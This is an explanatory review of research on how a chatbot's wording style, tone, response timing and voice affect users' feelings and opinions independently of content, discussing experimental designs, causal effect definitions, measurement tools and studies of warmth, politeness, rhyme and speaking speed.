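# How a chatbot's style, tone and pacing affect users' emotions and opinions, apart from what it says

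## What counts as style, tone and pacing, and what counts as content?

A chatbot can give the same news curtly or kindly, at once or after a wait, on a screen or aloud. The companies that build chatbots choose much of this manner of delivery, sometimes carefully and sometimes to save money. Researchers in psychology, marketing and computer science have begun to test whether the manner alone changes what users feel and come to believe.

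A chatbot's style, tone and pacing are hard to study separately from its content because they often change together. A friendlier answer is often longer and contains more advice, and a slower answer often comes from a more capable model. To test the effect of style, tone or pacing, an experimenter has to hold the content constant, which requires defining what counts as content.

*Content* here means the claims, reasons, instructions and offers in a message. *Wording style* means how these are phrased, including warmth (the friendliness, care and empathy that users perceive), politeness, hedging ("this may help" rather than "this helps"), sentence rhythm and emoji. *Delivery* means how the same words reach the user. On a screen, it includes latency (the time between the user's message and the start of the reply), streaming (the piece-by-piece display of a reply as the model writes it), display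 speed and pauses. In speech, it includes the voice and its prosody (pitch, loudness, rhythm and speed). *Pacing* is the timing of delivery. *Tone* is the attitude or emotion that a message seems to express, which can come from the wording or the voice.

*A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents* (Feine, Gnewuch and colleagues, 2019) divides the field differently, sorting chatbots' human-like signals into verbal, visual, auditory and invisible ones, with ten subcategories. Designers who want a checklist may prefer this taxonomy, but it is less useful for studying what happens when content stays fixed, because a verbal cue such as small talk also adds content.

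### One refusal notice, five ways

Suppose a shop's chatbot has to tell a customer that she will not get her money back.

| Version | What the customer receives | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | "We have refused your refund request because it arrived after the 30-day limit. You can appeal until 14 March." | (the baseline) |
| Warm paraphrase | "I'm so sorry, but we've had to refuse your refund request, because it arrived after the 30-day limit. You can still appeal, and you have until 14 March." | Wording style, and some content |
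| Slow stream | The plain words, which start after four seconds and appear at about two words a second | Delivery |
| Gentle voice | The plain words, spoken low and slowly, with a pause between the sentences | Delivery |
| Brisk voice | The plain words, spoken fast and brightly, with no pause | Delivery |

The plain notice contains four claims: the shop refused the request, the request was late, an appeal is possible, and the deadline is 14 March. The warm paraphrase keeps all four, so someone checking only those facts would judge the two versions equivalent. But "I'm so sorry" also implies that somebody regrets the decision, and "had to" implies that the shop had no choice. A customer who believes those two things has new reasons to think the shop fair. If she ends up less angry, that may be partly because of those reasons rather than the phrasing.

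Deleting the apology would restore the match, but it would also remove most of the warmth. *Mental Health Chatbots* (Moshirpour, Moshirpour and Sun, 2026) proposes an experiment on empathic tone that has the same problem. Two groups would get identical coping strategies, one in neutral language and the other with lines such as "That makes a lot of sense given what you're going through". The second group would also be told that their reaction is reasonable, which may matter more to a distressed person than a breathing exercise.

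Some changes in wording affect content less than others. Reordering clauses or changing the length of sentences adds almost no claims. Hedging affects content far more, since "you may win an appeal" and "you will win an appeal" commit the speaker to different things. Wording style is never wholly free of content, but an experimenter can keep the differences in content small.

Delivery can change without changing the content. The slow stream and the two spoken notices use exactly the same words as the plain version. A customer might infer from a four-second wait that somebody looked into her case, but that inference would be an effect of the delay, which an experiment on delay should measure. The two recordings should stress the same words, because heavy stress on "you" in "you can appeal" hints that other people cannot.

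### Three kinds of experiment

The cleanest experiments keep the words identical and vary the delivery. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain that everyday usage records are a poor substitute because long answers take longer to generate, hard questions draw long answers, and reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, are both slow and strong. They instead used compar:IA, a public website of the French Ministry of Culture where visitors put one prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. From March 2026, when a model had already answered the same opening prompt, the site randomly chose whether the visitor watched it write a fresh answer or saw a stored one appear in a fraction of a second. Many stored texts therefore appeared at both speeds, and Chen and colleagues could compare the two deliveries for 265 of them.

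A replay still differs from a stream in more than one way, because the replayed text arrives all at once and is complete much sooner. The slow refusal notice has the same flaw, since it both starts late and displays slowly. Such experiments can show that delivery matters, but they can't show which part of delivery caused the effect unless the experimenter varies the parts one at a time.

For wording, the nearest equivalent is the paraphrase experiment, in which the experimenter keeps the facts the same and rewrites the rest. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot whose suggested answer was right for half of them. They first generated neutral answers, both correct and incorrect, and then had a warm version of the chatbot rewrite them, so that both groups started from the same facts. This controls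 content more strictly than letting two chatbots answer separately. But the rewrite still added some content, because every warm answer opened with a compliment ("Amazing question!") and closed with an offer to explore the topic further. Participants could also keep chatting after the prepared answer, and a live model wrote those later warm replies with no neutral original to match.

A small branch of statistics deals with this problem. Write a text as $X = \{a(X), a^c(X)\}$, where $a(X)$ is the feature under study (1 for warm, 0 for neutral) and $a^c(X)$ is everything else in the text. Let $Y$ be the reader's response. Comparing the average response to warm texts with the average response to neutral ones gives the natural effect:

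$$\tau_{\text{natural}} = E[Y \mid a(X)=1] - E[Y \mid a(X)=0]$$

This figure includes whatever usually accompanies warmth. *Text-Transport* (2023) gives the example of optimism, which nearly always comes with positive emotion, so that a measured effect of optimism is partly an effect of cheerfulness. The isolated effect, which *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines, changes the feature alone and averages over all the forms that the rest of the text could take:

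$$\tau_{\text{isolated}} = E_{a^c}\left[\,Y(1,a^c) - Y(0,a^c)\,\right]$$

In a hypothetical case, warmth by itself adds 2 points to a customer's satisfaction, and a tip on how to appeal adds 4. If every warm notice includes the tip and no neutral one does, the natural effect is 6 points and the isolated effect is 2. A shop deciding whether to install the warm chatbot may want to know the natural effect, but only the isolated effect shows whether warmth works by itself.

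Random assignment does not isolate the effect of a single feature, such as tone, because researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, as *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) points out. Having a language model rewrite the texts does not solve this problem either. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) warns that steering a model toward one feature is "rarely 'surgical'" and probably changes other features that tend to occur with it.

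*Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) separates the property a writer intends from the property a reader perceives. This distinction is why experimenters ask participants how warm the chatbot seemed. In the test by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 on a seven-point scale and the neutral one 4.78. The neutral score was also above the midpoint, so the test compared two degrees of warmth.

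The most common experiment is looser than either of these. The researcher writes one set of instructions telling a chatbot to be friendly and another telling it to be direct, then lets both versions talk. This is easy to run and resembles how companies actually build chatbots. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, used it with a chatbot called NAVI, which guided 312 people across a map toward an embassy. Both versions had the same route, but the friendly one also gave encouragement, shared local tips and remarks about landmarks, and repeated instructions when a user seemed confused. Users of the friendly version found the embassy more often, but repeating instructions is practical help in any tone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of that help from the effect of friendliness. Derner and colleagues acknowledge that their two versions differ in more than linguistic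 form. Their check of the transcripts found distinct and stable patterns of emotional and social vocabulary in the friendly and direct replies, which confirms that the styles differed but does not establish that the information was equal.

Drift of this kind can be hard to spot. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), one chatbot adapted its replies to users' bodily signals and another did not. Their replies were about equally long, but in an average conversation, 67.9% of the adaptive chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 91.9% of the other's. The adaptive chatbot's conversations were also about three-quarters of a turn shorter. People rated it as more persuasive, but it is unclear whether asking fewer questions contributed to this.

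Persona experiments therefore support the weakest conclusions about style. The content changes along with the style, chance variation gives each participant a different conversation, and users' own messages make the conversations differ even more. The shop's chatbot, if told only to "be warm", might also explain how to write a good appeal, or say "couldn't approve just now" instead of "refused". If more customers then appealed, researchers couldn't tell whether the warmth or the changed content was responsible.

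### How researchers measure the effect

Psychologists often place a feeling on two scales, *valence* and *arousal*. The systematic review *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults* defines valence as running from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal as running from relaxed to aroused. A furious customer and a resigned one both have low valence, but the furious one has high arousal. The distinction matters particularly for delivery, because if a chatbot's gentle voice turns a customer's fury into resignation, a questionnaire that measures only valence may miss the change.

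The simplest way to measure how people feel is to ask them. With the Affective Slider, people set one marker between a frowning and a smiling face and another between a sleepy and a wide-awake face, and researchers score each from 0 to 100. *Multimodal In-Vehicle Hypoglycemia Warning for Drivers With Type 1 Diabetes* used it to test alarms in cars. An older tool, the Self-Assessment Manikin, uses rows of five drawn figures and a score from 1 to 9, as in *Viewing Loved Faces Inhibits Defense Reactions*. Self-reports are specific, but participants who guess what the experimenter hopes to find may adjust their answers to match. The question also has to be about the participant's own feelings, because a person can judge that a chatbot sounded sad without feeling sad.

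Bodily measures avoid the guessing but have other problems. Skin conductance rises when the sweat glands respond, and the car study treated it as a sign of arousal only. *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* found that reported arousal and reported valence each predicted skin conductance, but neither did once both were in the same model. A researcher cannot tell from a rise in skin conductance alone whether a voice touched the listener or annoyed her. Facial muscle activity is a better measure of valence. In *Read My Face*, it correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings across a set of pictures, but only at 0.41 among the pleasant pictures alone, so it seems better for distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant than for measuring degrees of pleasantness.

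Persuasion here means a measured change in a person's attitude, belief or choice. To measure attitudes, researchers typically ask people how much they agree with a statement, such as "The 30-day limit is fair", on a 0–100 scale before and after reading a message. If readers of the plain notice move from 40 to 43 and readers of the warm one move from 40 to 46, the warm wording added 3 points, because the plain notice also moved its readers by 3. Choices can be recorded without a scale, for example by noting whether a customer appeals. Yazan and colleagues counted how often participants picked the answer that the chatbot had suggested. They did not record what those participants would have answered unaided, but the difference between the two groups is still informative because participants were randomly assigned.

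Researchers can reasonably use attitudes in place of choices when comparing messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* drew on 317 studies of 22 kinds of message variation and found that their relative effects were very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. But many studies rely on ratings of how persuasive a message seemed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found such ratings used alongside attitude change, intentions, compliance and policy support, and cautioned that the ratings may overstate persuasive success.

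Choosing between two notices requires a comparison across messages, and a correlation across people doesn't provide one. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 cases, supports the use of ratings with a correlation of 0.41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, but that correlation is across people. Suppose three customers read the plain notice, rate its persuasiveness at 3, 4 and 5 out of 7, and shift their attitudes by 3, 5 and 7 points. Three others read the warm notice, rate it at 5, 6 and 7, and shift by 2, 4 and 6. Across all six people, the correlation between ratings and shifts is positive, about 0.38. Yet the warm notice, rated two points higher on average, shifts attitudes by an average of 4 points, compared with 5 for the plain notice.

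How much users like a chatbot's answers is also a misleading measure of whether their opinions changed. The satisfaction questionnaire that Derner and colleagues used, with totals from 19 to 133, records whether people enjoyed the exchange. Moshirpour and colleagues propose measuring perceived empathy and trust, which may precede persuasion but are not the same as persuasion. A vote on compar:IA records an actual choice between two answers, but a visitor can prefer one without changing her mind about anything.

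The number of participants limits what all of these measures can detect. According to Derner and colleagues, earlier experiments on chatbot style typically found differences of 0.25 to 0.40 standard deviations on outcomes such as trust and satisfaction, and reliably detecting a difference of 0.30 takes 170 to 180 people per group. Moshirpour and colleagues plan to have 25 per group, so finding no difference would be very weak evidence that empathic tone has no effect.

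Some researchers use a second language model instead of people, either as the one to be persuaded or as the judge. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests of this general kind on the same fifteen models. Seven models came first on at least one test, and the average rank correlation among the eight tests that gave reliable scores was 0.25. The rankings differed partly because some models refused the manipulative tasks and scored zero on them. A claim that one chatbot is "more persuasive" than another therefore means little unless the reader knows which test was used.

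## How do style and delivery affect people in human communication?

Psychologists were studying the effects of style and delivery long before chatbots existed, using actors, poems, proverbs and product reviews. They have proposed that listeners may catch a speaker's mood, that a sentence may seem truer because it is easy to read, and that a voice may suggest how sure the speaker is or make an argument easier or harder to follow. The evidence is best for voice, because experimenters can change the delivery while keeping every word the same.

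### Catching an emotion

Emotional contagion means taking on an emotion because another person expresses it. The best-known explanation, from the psychologists Elaine Hatfield, John Cacioppo and Richard Rapson, begins with physical mimicry. According to a definition quoted in *Inter-City Emotional Synchrony Is Conditional on Mobility Patterns*, people "automatically mimic and synchronize" their expressions, voices, postures and movements with those of others. Someone talking to a gloomy colleague lets her face droop and her voice flatten. Her brain registers these changes, which usually accompany sadness, and she begins to feel a little sad. *Emotional Contagion*, a study of social media during the COVID-19 pandemic, calls these stages imitation, feedback and infection. It also reports that early researchers thought the process was unconscious, while later ones argued that people can consciously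 regulate it.

Another explanation, social appraisal, is that people infer what another person's emotion means. An airline passenger who sees a frightened flight attendant may become frightened too, without copying the attendant's face, because the fear is evidence that something is wrong with the plane. Both processes can operate at once, but they would sometimes have opposite effects. Suppose a shop assistant cheerfully refuses a refund. Mimicking him should make the customer slightly more cheerful, but concluding from his cheerfulness that he doesn't care about her money should make her angrier. Context probably affects which happens. *Kick Cat Effect* notes that the social setting can change how much emotion people catch, particularly when a facial expression is weak or ambiguous.

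Plain text has no face or voice to copy, so emotional contagion through text is harder to explain by mimicry. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock tested for it in a famous Facebook experiment published in 2014. *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research* describes how they reduced the amount of positive or negative content in users' news feeds and looked for changes in what those users posted. Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote less positively, and users who saw fewer negative posts wrote less negatively, though the effect was very small.

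The experiment also changed the content of users' feeds, not just the tone. Removing a cheerful post removed the news in it, such as a wedding or a new job, so a user with a gloomier feed had less good news to respond to. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, describe experiments of this type as "massive-scale content manipulation". The outcome measure was also a problem, because Kramer and his colleagues counted words in posts and did not ask anyone how they felt. A person may write more soberly out of tact when her friends are having a bad week, without feeling worse herself.

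In *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014) used rainfall to study how emotions spread on Facebook without altering anyone's feed. Rain changed the emotional content of users' posts, and also that of their friends' posts in cities where it wasn't raining. Rain in one city cannot directly affect someone's mood in a dry one, so the influence probably passed between the friends. This is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation between friends' moods, but it still does not separate tone from content. For example, a post about a football match cancelled because of rain conveys news as well as disappointment. Both Facebook studies suggest that emotional messages affect what readers write, but neither shows that tone would do so if the news stayed the same.

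### Rhyme, metre and ease of reading

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in information *processing fluency*. Rhyme and metre can increase it by setting up expectations. *Parallelisms and deviations*, a paper on poetic language, explains that systematic repetition narrows the possible continuations of a line, so a reader can partly predict the next word. The reader then needs less effort to take that word in. If the reader mistakes this ease for a sign that the statement is true, the rhyme makes the statement more believable without giving a reason to believe it.

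McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000), in *Birds of a feather flock conjointly (?)*, tested whether rhyme makes unfamiliar sayings about human behaviour seem more accurate. Some participants judged an original such as "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals", and others judged a version ending in "alcohol unmasks". According to The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth*, the researchers collected 30 rhyming sayings and replaced the final word of each with a synonym. Participants judged the rhyming originals more accurate. Sutton (2023), in *rhyme as reason effect in psychology*, quotes the researchers' explanation that people mistake the extra fluency of rhyme for conviction that the statement is true.

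Replacing "treasure" with "riches" changes little besides the style, since both words promise the same thing. But a substitute can be clumsier as well as unrhymed, and "alcohol unmasks" does sound unfinished. The advantage of rhyme also shrank when the researchers cautioned participants to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. That supports the fluency explanation, because people who know why a sentence feels smooth have less reason to take the smoothness as evidence that it is true. It also suggests that the effect is fragile. Judging the accuracy of a one-line proverb is also different from changing one's mind about a policy, because people usually have other information about a policy to go by.

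An experiment with poetry is more revealing about felt emotion. In *Aesthetic and Emotional Effects of Meter and Rhyme in Poetry*, Obermeier, Menninghaus and colleagues (2013) took four-line stanzas from nineteenth- and twentieth-century German poems and made versions without rhyme, without regular metre, and without either. They also made versions in pseudowords, which sound like German but mean nothing. Participants rated how much they liked each stanza, how intense their emotional response was, what emotion the stanza expressed, and what emotion they felt.

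According to the summary in *Language play facilitates language learning*, metre and rhyme both raised liking and emotional intensity when people listened to verse. Rhyme also made their reported feelings more positive, especially when the stanzas consisted of made-up words. Because these stanzas contain no claims, reasons or news that could account for the difference, this is unusually direct evidence that sound patterns alone can affect how people say they feel. Still, participants were asked to listen to verse and rate it, and someone who enjoys the sound of a stanza may mark every positive scale a little higher.

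### A confident voice

Listeners can learn things about a speaker from the voice that are not in the words. Van Zant and Berger (2019), in *How the Voice Persuades*, asked speakers to record the same text twice, once as they would normally read it and once in a way that might persuade listeners. The speakers could use their voices however they liked but had to keep to the text, which they did apart from a few stray words and hesitations. Each online participant then heard one recording. In the results below, *d* is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations.

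| Experiment | Speakers | Listeners | Text | Normal reading | Persuasive reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 713 | A prepared review of a smart TV | 5.01 out of 7 for liking the TV | 5.17 (*d* = 0.15) |
| 2 | 49 | 1,104 | A similar review, in which some speakers announced that they wanted to convince the listener | 4.78 out of 7 | 4.98 (*d* = 0.18) |
| 3 | 45 | 1,086 | The speaker's own praise of a short task | 4.51 out of 7 for liking the task | 4.86 (*d* = 0.28) |
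| 4B | 2 | 1,313 | The speaker's own praise of the same task | 76% chose the task | 81% chose it |

These effects are small but consistent. The first result only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.049) and would be weak evidence on its own, but Van Zant and Berger then obtained the same result in larger samples and with a real choice. The small size of the effect also helps explain why Hall (1980) found no effect on persuasion in a similar study with 43 participants. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations takes roughly 700 people in each group. The rise from 76% to 81% may be larger than an average speaker would achieve, because Van Zant and Berger deliberately chose two speakers for that experiment whose persuasive readings differed from their normal ones mainly in volume.

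A persuasive voice can work even when listeners notice the attempt to persuade them. In the third experiment, listeners agreed more strongly that the speaker was obviously trying to persuade them after a persuasive reading (an average of 4.56 out of 7) than after a normal one (4.18), yet they were also more favourable to the task after the persuasive reading. In the second, the announcement "I would like to convince you to purchase this Smart TV" lowered liking by 0.38 points, but the persuasive reading helped about as much with the announcement as without it. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh's caution did weaken the effect of rhyme, but it told people how to discount the form of a sentence, whereas the announcement only told them what the speaker wanted.

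Van Zant and Berger suggest that the persuasive readings worked because they sounded more confident. A confident reviewer seems to mean what she says, and listeners find it hard to tell whether confidence in a voice is faked. Ratings of the speaker's confidence rose in all four experiments with listeners, from 5.15 to 5.74 out of 7 in the last one. Once the researchers adjusted for those ratings, the effect of the voice on attitudes or choice mostly disappeared. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the same listeners supplied both judgments, and someone who liked the TV for another reason might have remembered the reviewer as more confident.

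The researchers also measured the recordings from the first three experiments. When speakers tried to persuade, they spoke louder, at a higher pitch and somewhat faster, and they varied their volume more. Volume and its variation predicted listeners' attitudes, but pitch, speaking speed, pauses and rising or falling intonation at the end of the recording did not. This comparison is correlational, and people reading aloud naturally vary their speed only a little, so larger changes in speed could still affect attitudes.

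### Why fast speech can help or hurt an argument

Experiments that deliberately changed speaking speed have produced contradictory results. In a 1976 experiment by Norman Miller and colleagues, trained actors were more persuasive when they spoke faster. *Vocal Speed and Processing of Persuasive Messages* (Guyer, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) lists that experiment among several in which speed increased persuasion, along with others in which it reduced persuasion or made no general difference. Some of the disagreement may come from the methods. An actor who speeds up may also get louder or raise his pitch, and compressing a recording can make the voice sound unnatural. But a theory of persuasion from the 1980s gives a reason to expect mixed results even without these problems.

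In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, *elaboration* means careful thought about a message, which depends on whether a person is motivated and able to think about it. The same feature of a voice can affect listeners differently depending on how much thought they are giving the message.

A shop might use a recorded message, read in a confident voice, to defend its 30-day refund limit. A customer who is barely listening may decide the speaker is probably right because he sounds sure. A customer with a lot of money at stake examines the reasons, but the voice may still bias her by bringing more favourable thoughts to mind. It may also make her trust the thoughts she already has. If a customer is moderately interested, the voice can change how closely she listens, and whether that helps the shop depends on how good its reasons are.

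*Speech Rate, Intonation, and Pitch* (Guyer, Fabrigar and Vaughan-Johnston, 2019) describes three experiments designed to test whether a confident voice serves as a shortcut to an opinion or biases people's thinking. The first, with 394 participants, combined conditions that encouraged people to think more or less about the message with fast or slow speech and falling or rising intonation. This design can show whether a confident voice affects opinions directly when people think little and through their thoughts when they think hard. *Falling vocal intonation signals speaker confidence and conditionally boosts persuasion* (Vaughan-Johnston et al., 2024) concludes that falling intonation makes a speaker seem confident but increases persuasion only under some conditions. This may be one reason Van Zant and Berger found no general relationship between intonation and attitudes.

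Researchers measure how closely people examine a message by giving some participants strong arguments and others weak ones. The two groups' responses should differ greatly only if people are paying attention. For example, attentive listeners might rate a proposal at 6 out of 7 after strong arguments and 3 after weak ones, a gap of 3 points. Distracted listeners might rate it at 5 and 4, a gap of 1. In this case, distraction lowers the rating after strong arguments by a point and raises the rating after weak ones by a point.

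In a 1995 experiment, Smith and Shaffer played messages at 180 or 220 words a minute. At the faster speed, the strength of the arguments had less effect on how persuasive listeners found them, for both highly and moderately relevant topics. Faster speech increased persuasion overall only for the moderately relevant topics.

Listeners' existing opinions matter for a similar reason. The blog post *How To Speak Persuasively* describes an earlier experiment by the same pair, from 1991, in which students heard arguments for or against keeping the legal drinking age in the United States at 21. Fast speech was the most persuasive and slow speech the least when students disliked the side they heard, but the order was reversed when they already favoured it. A plausible reason is that fast speech leaves opponents less time to think of objections and supporters less time to find further reasons to agree.

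Guyer and colleagues suspected that comparing only two speeds had hidden part of the pattern. Very slow speech may tire or bore people, and very fast speech may outrun them, so attention could be greatest somewhere between. In their first experiment, 332 Canadian undergraduates heard a woman recommend that students get lower tuition fees in return for part-time work at their university. Software changed her speed to 113, 148, 192 or 197 words a minute and left her pitch and intonation alone. If $s$ is the change in speed, as a proportion of her natural rate and measured from the average of the four conditions, the fitted gap in attitude between strong and weak arguments is:

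$$G(s) = 2.10 - 0.45\,s - 17.40\,s^2$$

The squared term makes the strong arguments' advantage smaller at both extremes of speed. Assuming groups of equal size, the formula gives an advantage of about 0.8 points for the slowest voice, 2.0 for the next, then 1.5 and 1.3 for the two fastest. The slowest speech reduced the advantage most, which a comparison of only normal and fast speech could not have shown.

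Ratings of the speaker's confidence also rose with speed, from 2.95 out of 7 at the slowest rate to 5.89 at 192 words a minute, then fell to 5.39 at 197. A half-point drop is oddly large for five extra words a minute, and chance may have contributed to it. In a second experiment, with 307 students at a Spanish university, slowing the natural voice from 174 to 113 words a minute did not clearly change the gap, but speeding the voice up to 202 narrowed the gap. The researchers had predicted a straight-line effect and adopted the curve afterwards.

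They then pooled these data with four more experiments, for a total of 3,958 participants. Not every experiment supported the curve on its own. In the pooled data, speed had no straight-line effect on the gap. The curve remained statistically significant (*p* = 0.031), but its squared term fell from 17.40 to 2.56. With the smaller term, a speed 25% away from the centre reduces the gap by only about 0.16 points. Participants' sense of whether they could follow the message explained the pattern better than the speaker's apparent confidence did. The gap was 1.15 points among people who felt well able to follow and 0.80 among those who felt less able. So speed probably affects how well people judge an argument, mainly by making it hard to follow, but the effect is slight within the range of ordinary speech. The most persuasive speed also depends on the quality of the arguments, because haste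 helps a speaker with poor arguments and harms one with good ones.

### Why people might respond to a machine in the same way

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social habits to computers without believing that computers have feelings. For example, someone might thank a cash machine without thinking it will be pleased. On this view, a warm or confident chatbot could produce some of the same reactions as a warm or confident person, even in users who don't think it has a mind.

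Some of the mechanisms do not depend on such habits. A rhyme is just as easy to read, and a recording at 220 words a minute just as hard to follow, whether a person or a computer produced it. If mimicry is as automatic as Hatfield and her colleagues proposed, it might need only an expressive voice to copy. Emotional contagion may also occur between people and machines, since *Social Bots' Sentiment Engagement in Health Emergencies* mentions it between humans and robots on social media. But it is mostly emotional content that spreads there, so this evidence has the same weakness as the Facebook evidence.

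Other mechanisms depend on what the listener believes about the speaker. A frightened flight attendant alarms passengers because they believe she knows about planes and fears a crash. A user who thinks a chatbot fears nothing has no reason to treat its worried tone as a warning. Similarly, a long pause suggests effort only if the user thinks the chatbot is working during it. The effect of a confident tone may be the least likely to carry over to chatbots. Van Zant and Berger's listeners could reasonably trust how a speaker sounded, because people have limited control over their voices. A designer can choose a synthetic voice's tone separately from the answer, so a user who knows this has good grounds for ignoring the confident tone.

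## Does a chatbot's emotional tone change how users feel?

People report somewhat different feelings after chatting with a friendly chatbot than with a curt or confrontational one. The differences are clearest when one version is unpleasant. Adding warmth to a chatbot that is already polite helps less reliably, and expressions of sympathy sometimes annoy people. Almost all the evidence comes from questionnaires, and most of the experiments changed some content along with the tone.

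### An early experiment with pleasant and unpleasant bots

*The Dynamics of Emotional Chats with Bots* (Tadić, Gligorijević and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 91 people each had three seven-minute text chats with the same program. In one chat, the bot was polite and supportive and looked for similarities with the user. In another, it was confrontational and dwelt on differences. In the remaining chat, it was businesslike and ignored any emotion the user expressed. The order was random, and everyone knew they were talking to a machine. After each chat, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 5, including "I noticed a positive emotional change in myself during the interaction" and a matching statement about negative change.

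The bot's manner affected those two ratings more than ratings of how realistic or coherent the conversation was. Users also used fewer positive emotion words and more angry ones with the negative bot than with the positive one, although they wrote just as much and replied just as quickly.

Participants read the statements before their first chat and met both a pleasant and an unpleasant bot, so they could easily guess which answers the researchers expected. The bots also said different things, because the program chose different scripts for each manner and added or removed emotional words only when it had no suitable script. Users have good reason to feel annoyed after a bot contradicts them for seven minutes, whatever its tone. The experiment is better evidence that people can react emotionally to something they know is a program than that tone alone causes the reaction.

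### Friendly, polite and blunt assistants

The NAVI experiment, in which a friendly or direct chatbot guided people to an embassy on a map, controlled the content more closely. Users of the friendly version averaged 101.87 on a satisfaction scale from 19 to 133, compared with 95.86 for the direct version (*d* = 0.36). Nobody learned during the experiment whether they had found the right building, so being told they had succeeded can't explain the gap in satisfaction. The gap was almost as large (*d* = 0.34) after Derner and colleagues adjusted for success, gender and how often people used chatbots. But the friendly version also gave more help, which may have pleased people regardless of its tone.

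Chatbot style accounted for about 3% of the variation in satisfaction. It did not significantly affect how natural or helpful people found the conversation, or whether they would rather have asked a human.

The direct version was instructed to be "direct, brief, curt, and to the point" and not to offer clarification, so the six-point difference may reflect a dislike of curtness as much as a liking for warmth. Separating the two would require a third chatbot that was neither warm nor curt. The experiment's third group followed written directions without a chatbot and did not fill in the satisfaction questionnaire.

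In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine themselves in two everyday situations, such as choosing a fast-food dinner soon after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. Participants told a chatbot what they planned to do, and it replied with one or two sentences discouraging them. The direct version told them what not to do and what to do instead. The polite version made suggestions with phrases such as "have you considered". A third version used what the researchers call verbal leakage, in which the chatbot seems to let its disapproval slip and then corrects itself, as when it called one planned purchase "a, um, less necessary—I mean—a large TV purchase". Participants then rated the specific emotions the message made them feel on scales from 1 to 7.

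| Average rating | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Guilt | 2.29 | 2.10 | 2.53 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

Anger was 0.70 standard deviations lower after polite messages than after direct ones, and 0.64 lower than after verbal leakage. These are large differences for an experiment on chatbot style. But every average rating was well below 4, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant denied feeling angry even after a direct message. The difference in guilt between the polite and leakage versions was smaller (*d* = 0.38) and less certain. The analysis seems to treat each person's two conversations as coming from different people, which makes the estimates look more precise than they are. The differences in anger are probably large enough to still appear in a stricter analysis.

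Politeness seems to have reduced excitement as well as anger. Polite messages were the least surprising, and some participants said they felt "underwhelmed" or bored. Some people found verbal leakage funny, like a sarcastic friend, while others found it rude.

Cox and colleagues explain the anger as *reactance*, the irritation and resistance people feel when something seems to threaten their freedom to choose. One participant who had planned to stay up watching television said the direct message "Made me want to watch TV just to spite the algorithm". People were annoyed because they felt the chatbot was ordering them about, a reaction that social appraisal can explain. This differs from emotional contagion, and mimicry cannot explain it, because the direct chatbot expressed no anger.

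The messages also differed in content. A polite reply might include "I respect your choice" or mention a health benefit, which the direct replies did not. The leakage replies often implied that the user's plan was unhealthy or wasteful. This criticism may have caused more of the anger than the hesitations did. Researchers could test this by adding the same "um" to a message without criticism.

### How expressive should a chatbot be?

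Rahman and Desai (2025), in *Vibe Check*, tested whether people prefer a chatbot with more personality. They had 150 people spend up to ten minutes planning a day in New York with an assistant built on GPT-4o. The researchers set the assistant low on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability for a third of the participants, and medium or high on all five traits for the others. In an example from the news site Infobae, the low version answered a question about culture in Manhattan with a plain list of options. The medium version added some context and a restrained offer to say more, and the high version wrote enthusiastically about a cultural playground.

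People rated the medium version above the low one on enjoyment, liking, trust, perceived intelligence, human-likeness and willingness to use it. They rated it above the high version only on liking and perceived intelligence. Enjoyment, the measure closest to a feeling, did not differ significantly between medium and high. The experiment therefore suggests that, beyond some point, more expressiveness makes a chatbot less likeable, but not that it makes the conversation less enjoyable. Desai told reporters that people may have felt the machine was trying too hard to seem human, which is plausible, but the experiment's ratings didn't test it.

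The low version's poor scores are hard to attribute to tone alone. That version was meant to be low in conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability as well as enthusiasm, and its instructions covered behaviour as well as phrasing. Participants may have disliked a careless or disagreeable assistant more than an inexpressive one.

Rahman and Desai also asked whether people prefer a chatbot with a personality like their own. They calculated how closely each user matched the assistant:

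$$\text{alignment} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(P_i - C_i)^2}}{\sqrt{80}}$$

Here $P_i$ is the user's score on trait $i$, from 1 to 5, and $C_i$ is the assistant's level on that trait (1, 3 or 5). Dividing by $\sqrt{80}$, the largest possible distance, keeps the result between 0 and 1. A user who scores 4, 4, 3, 4 and 3 on the five traits has an alignment of 0.81 with the medium assistant, 0.63 with the high one and 0.34 with the low one.

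Users with higher alignment gave better ratings, and a mismatch in extraversion was among the most damaging. But the alignment formula favours the medium assistant, which always scores at least 0.5 because it is never more than two points from any user on any trait. Across all three groups, high alignment therefore partly means that a person used the medium assistant, which people may have liked for other reasons. Showing that similarity itself matters would require comparing people who used the same assistant.

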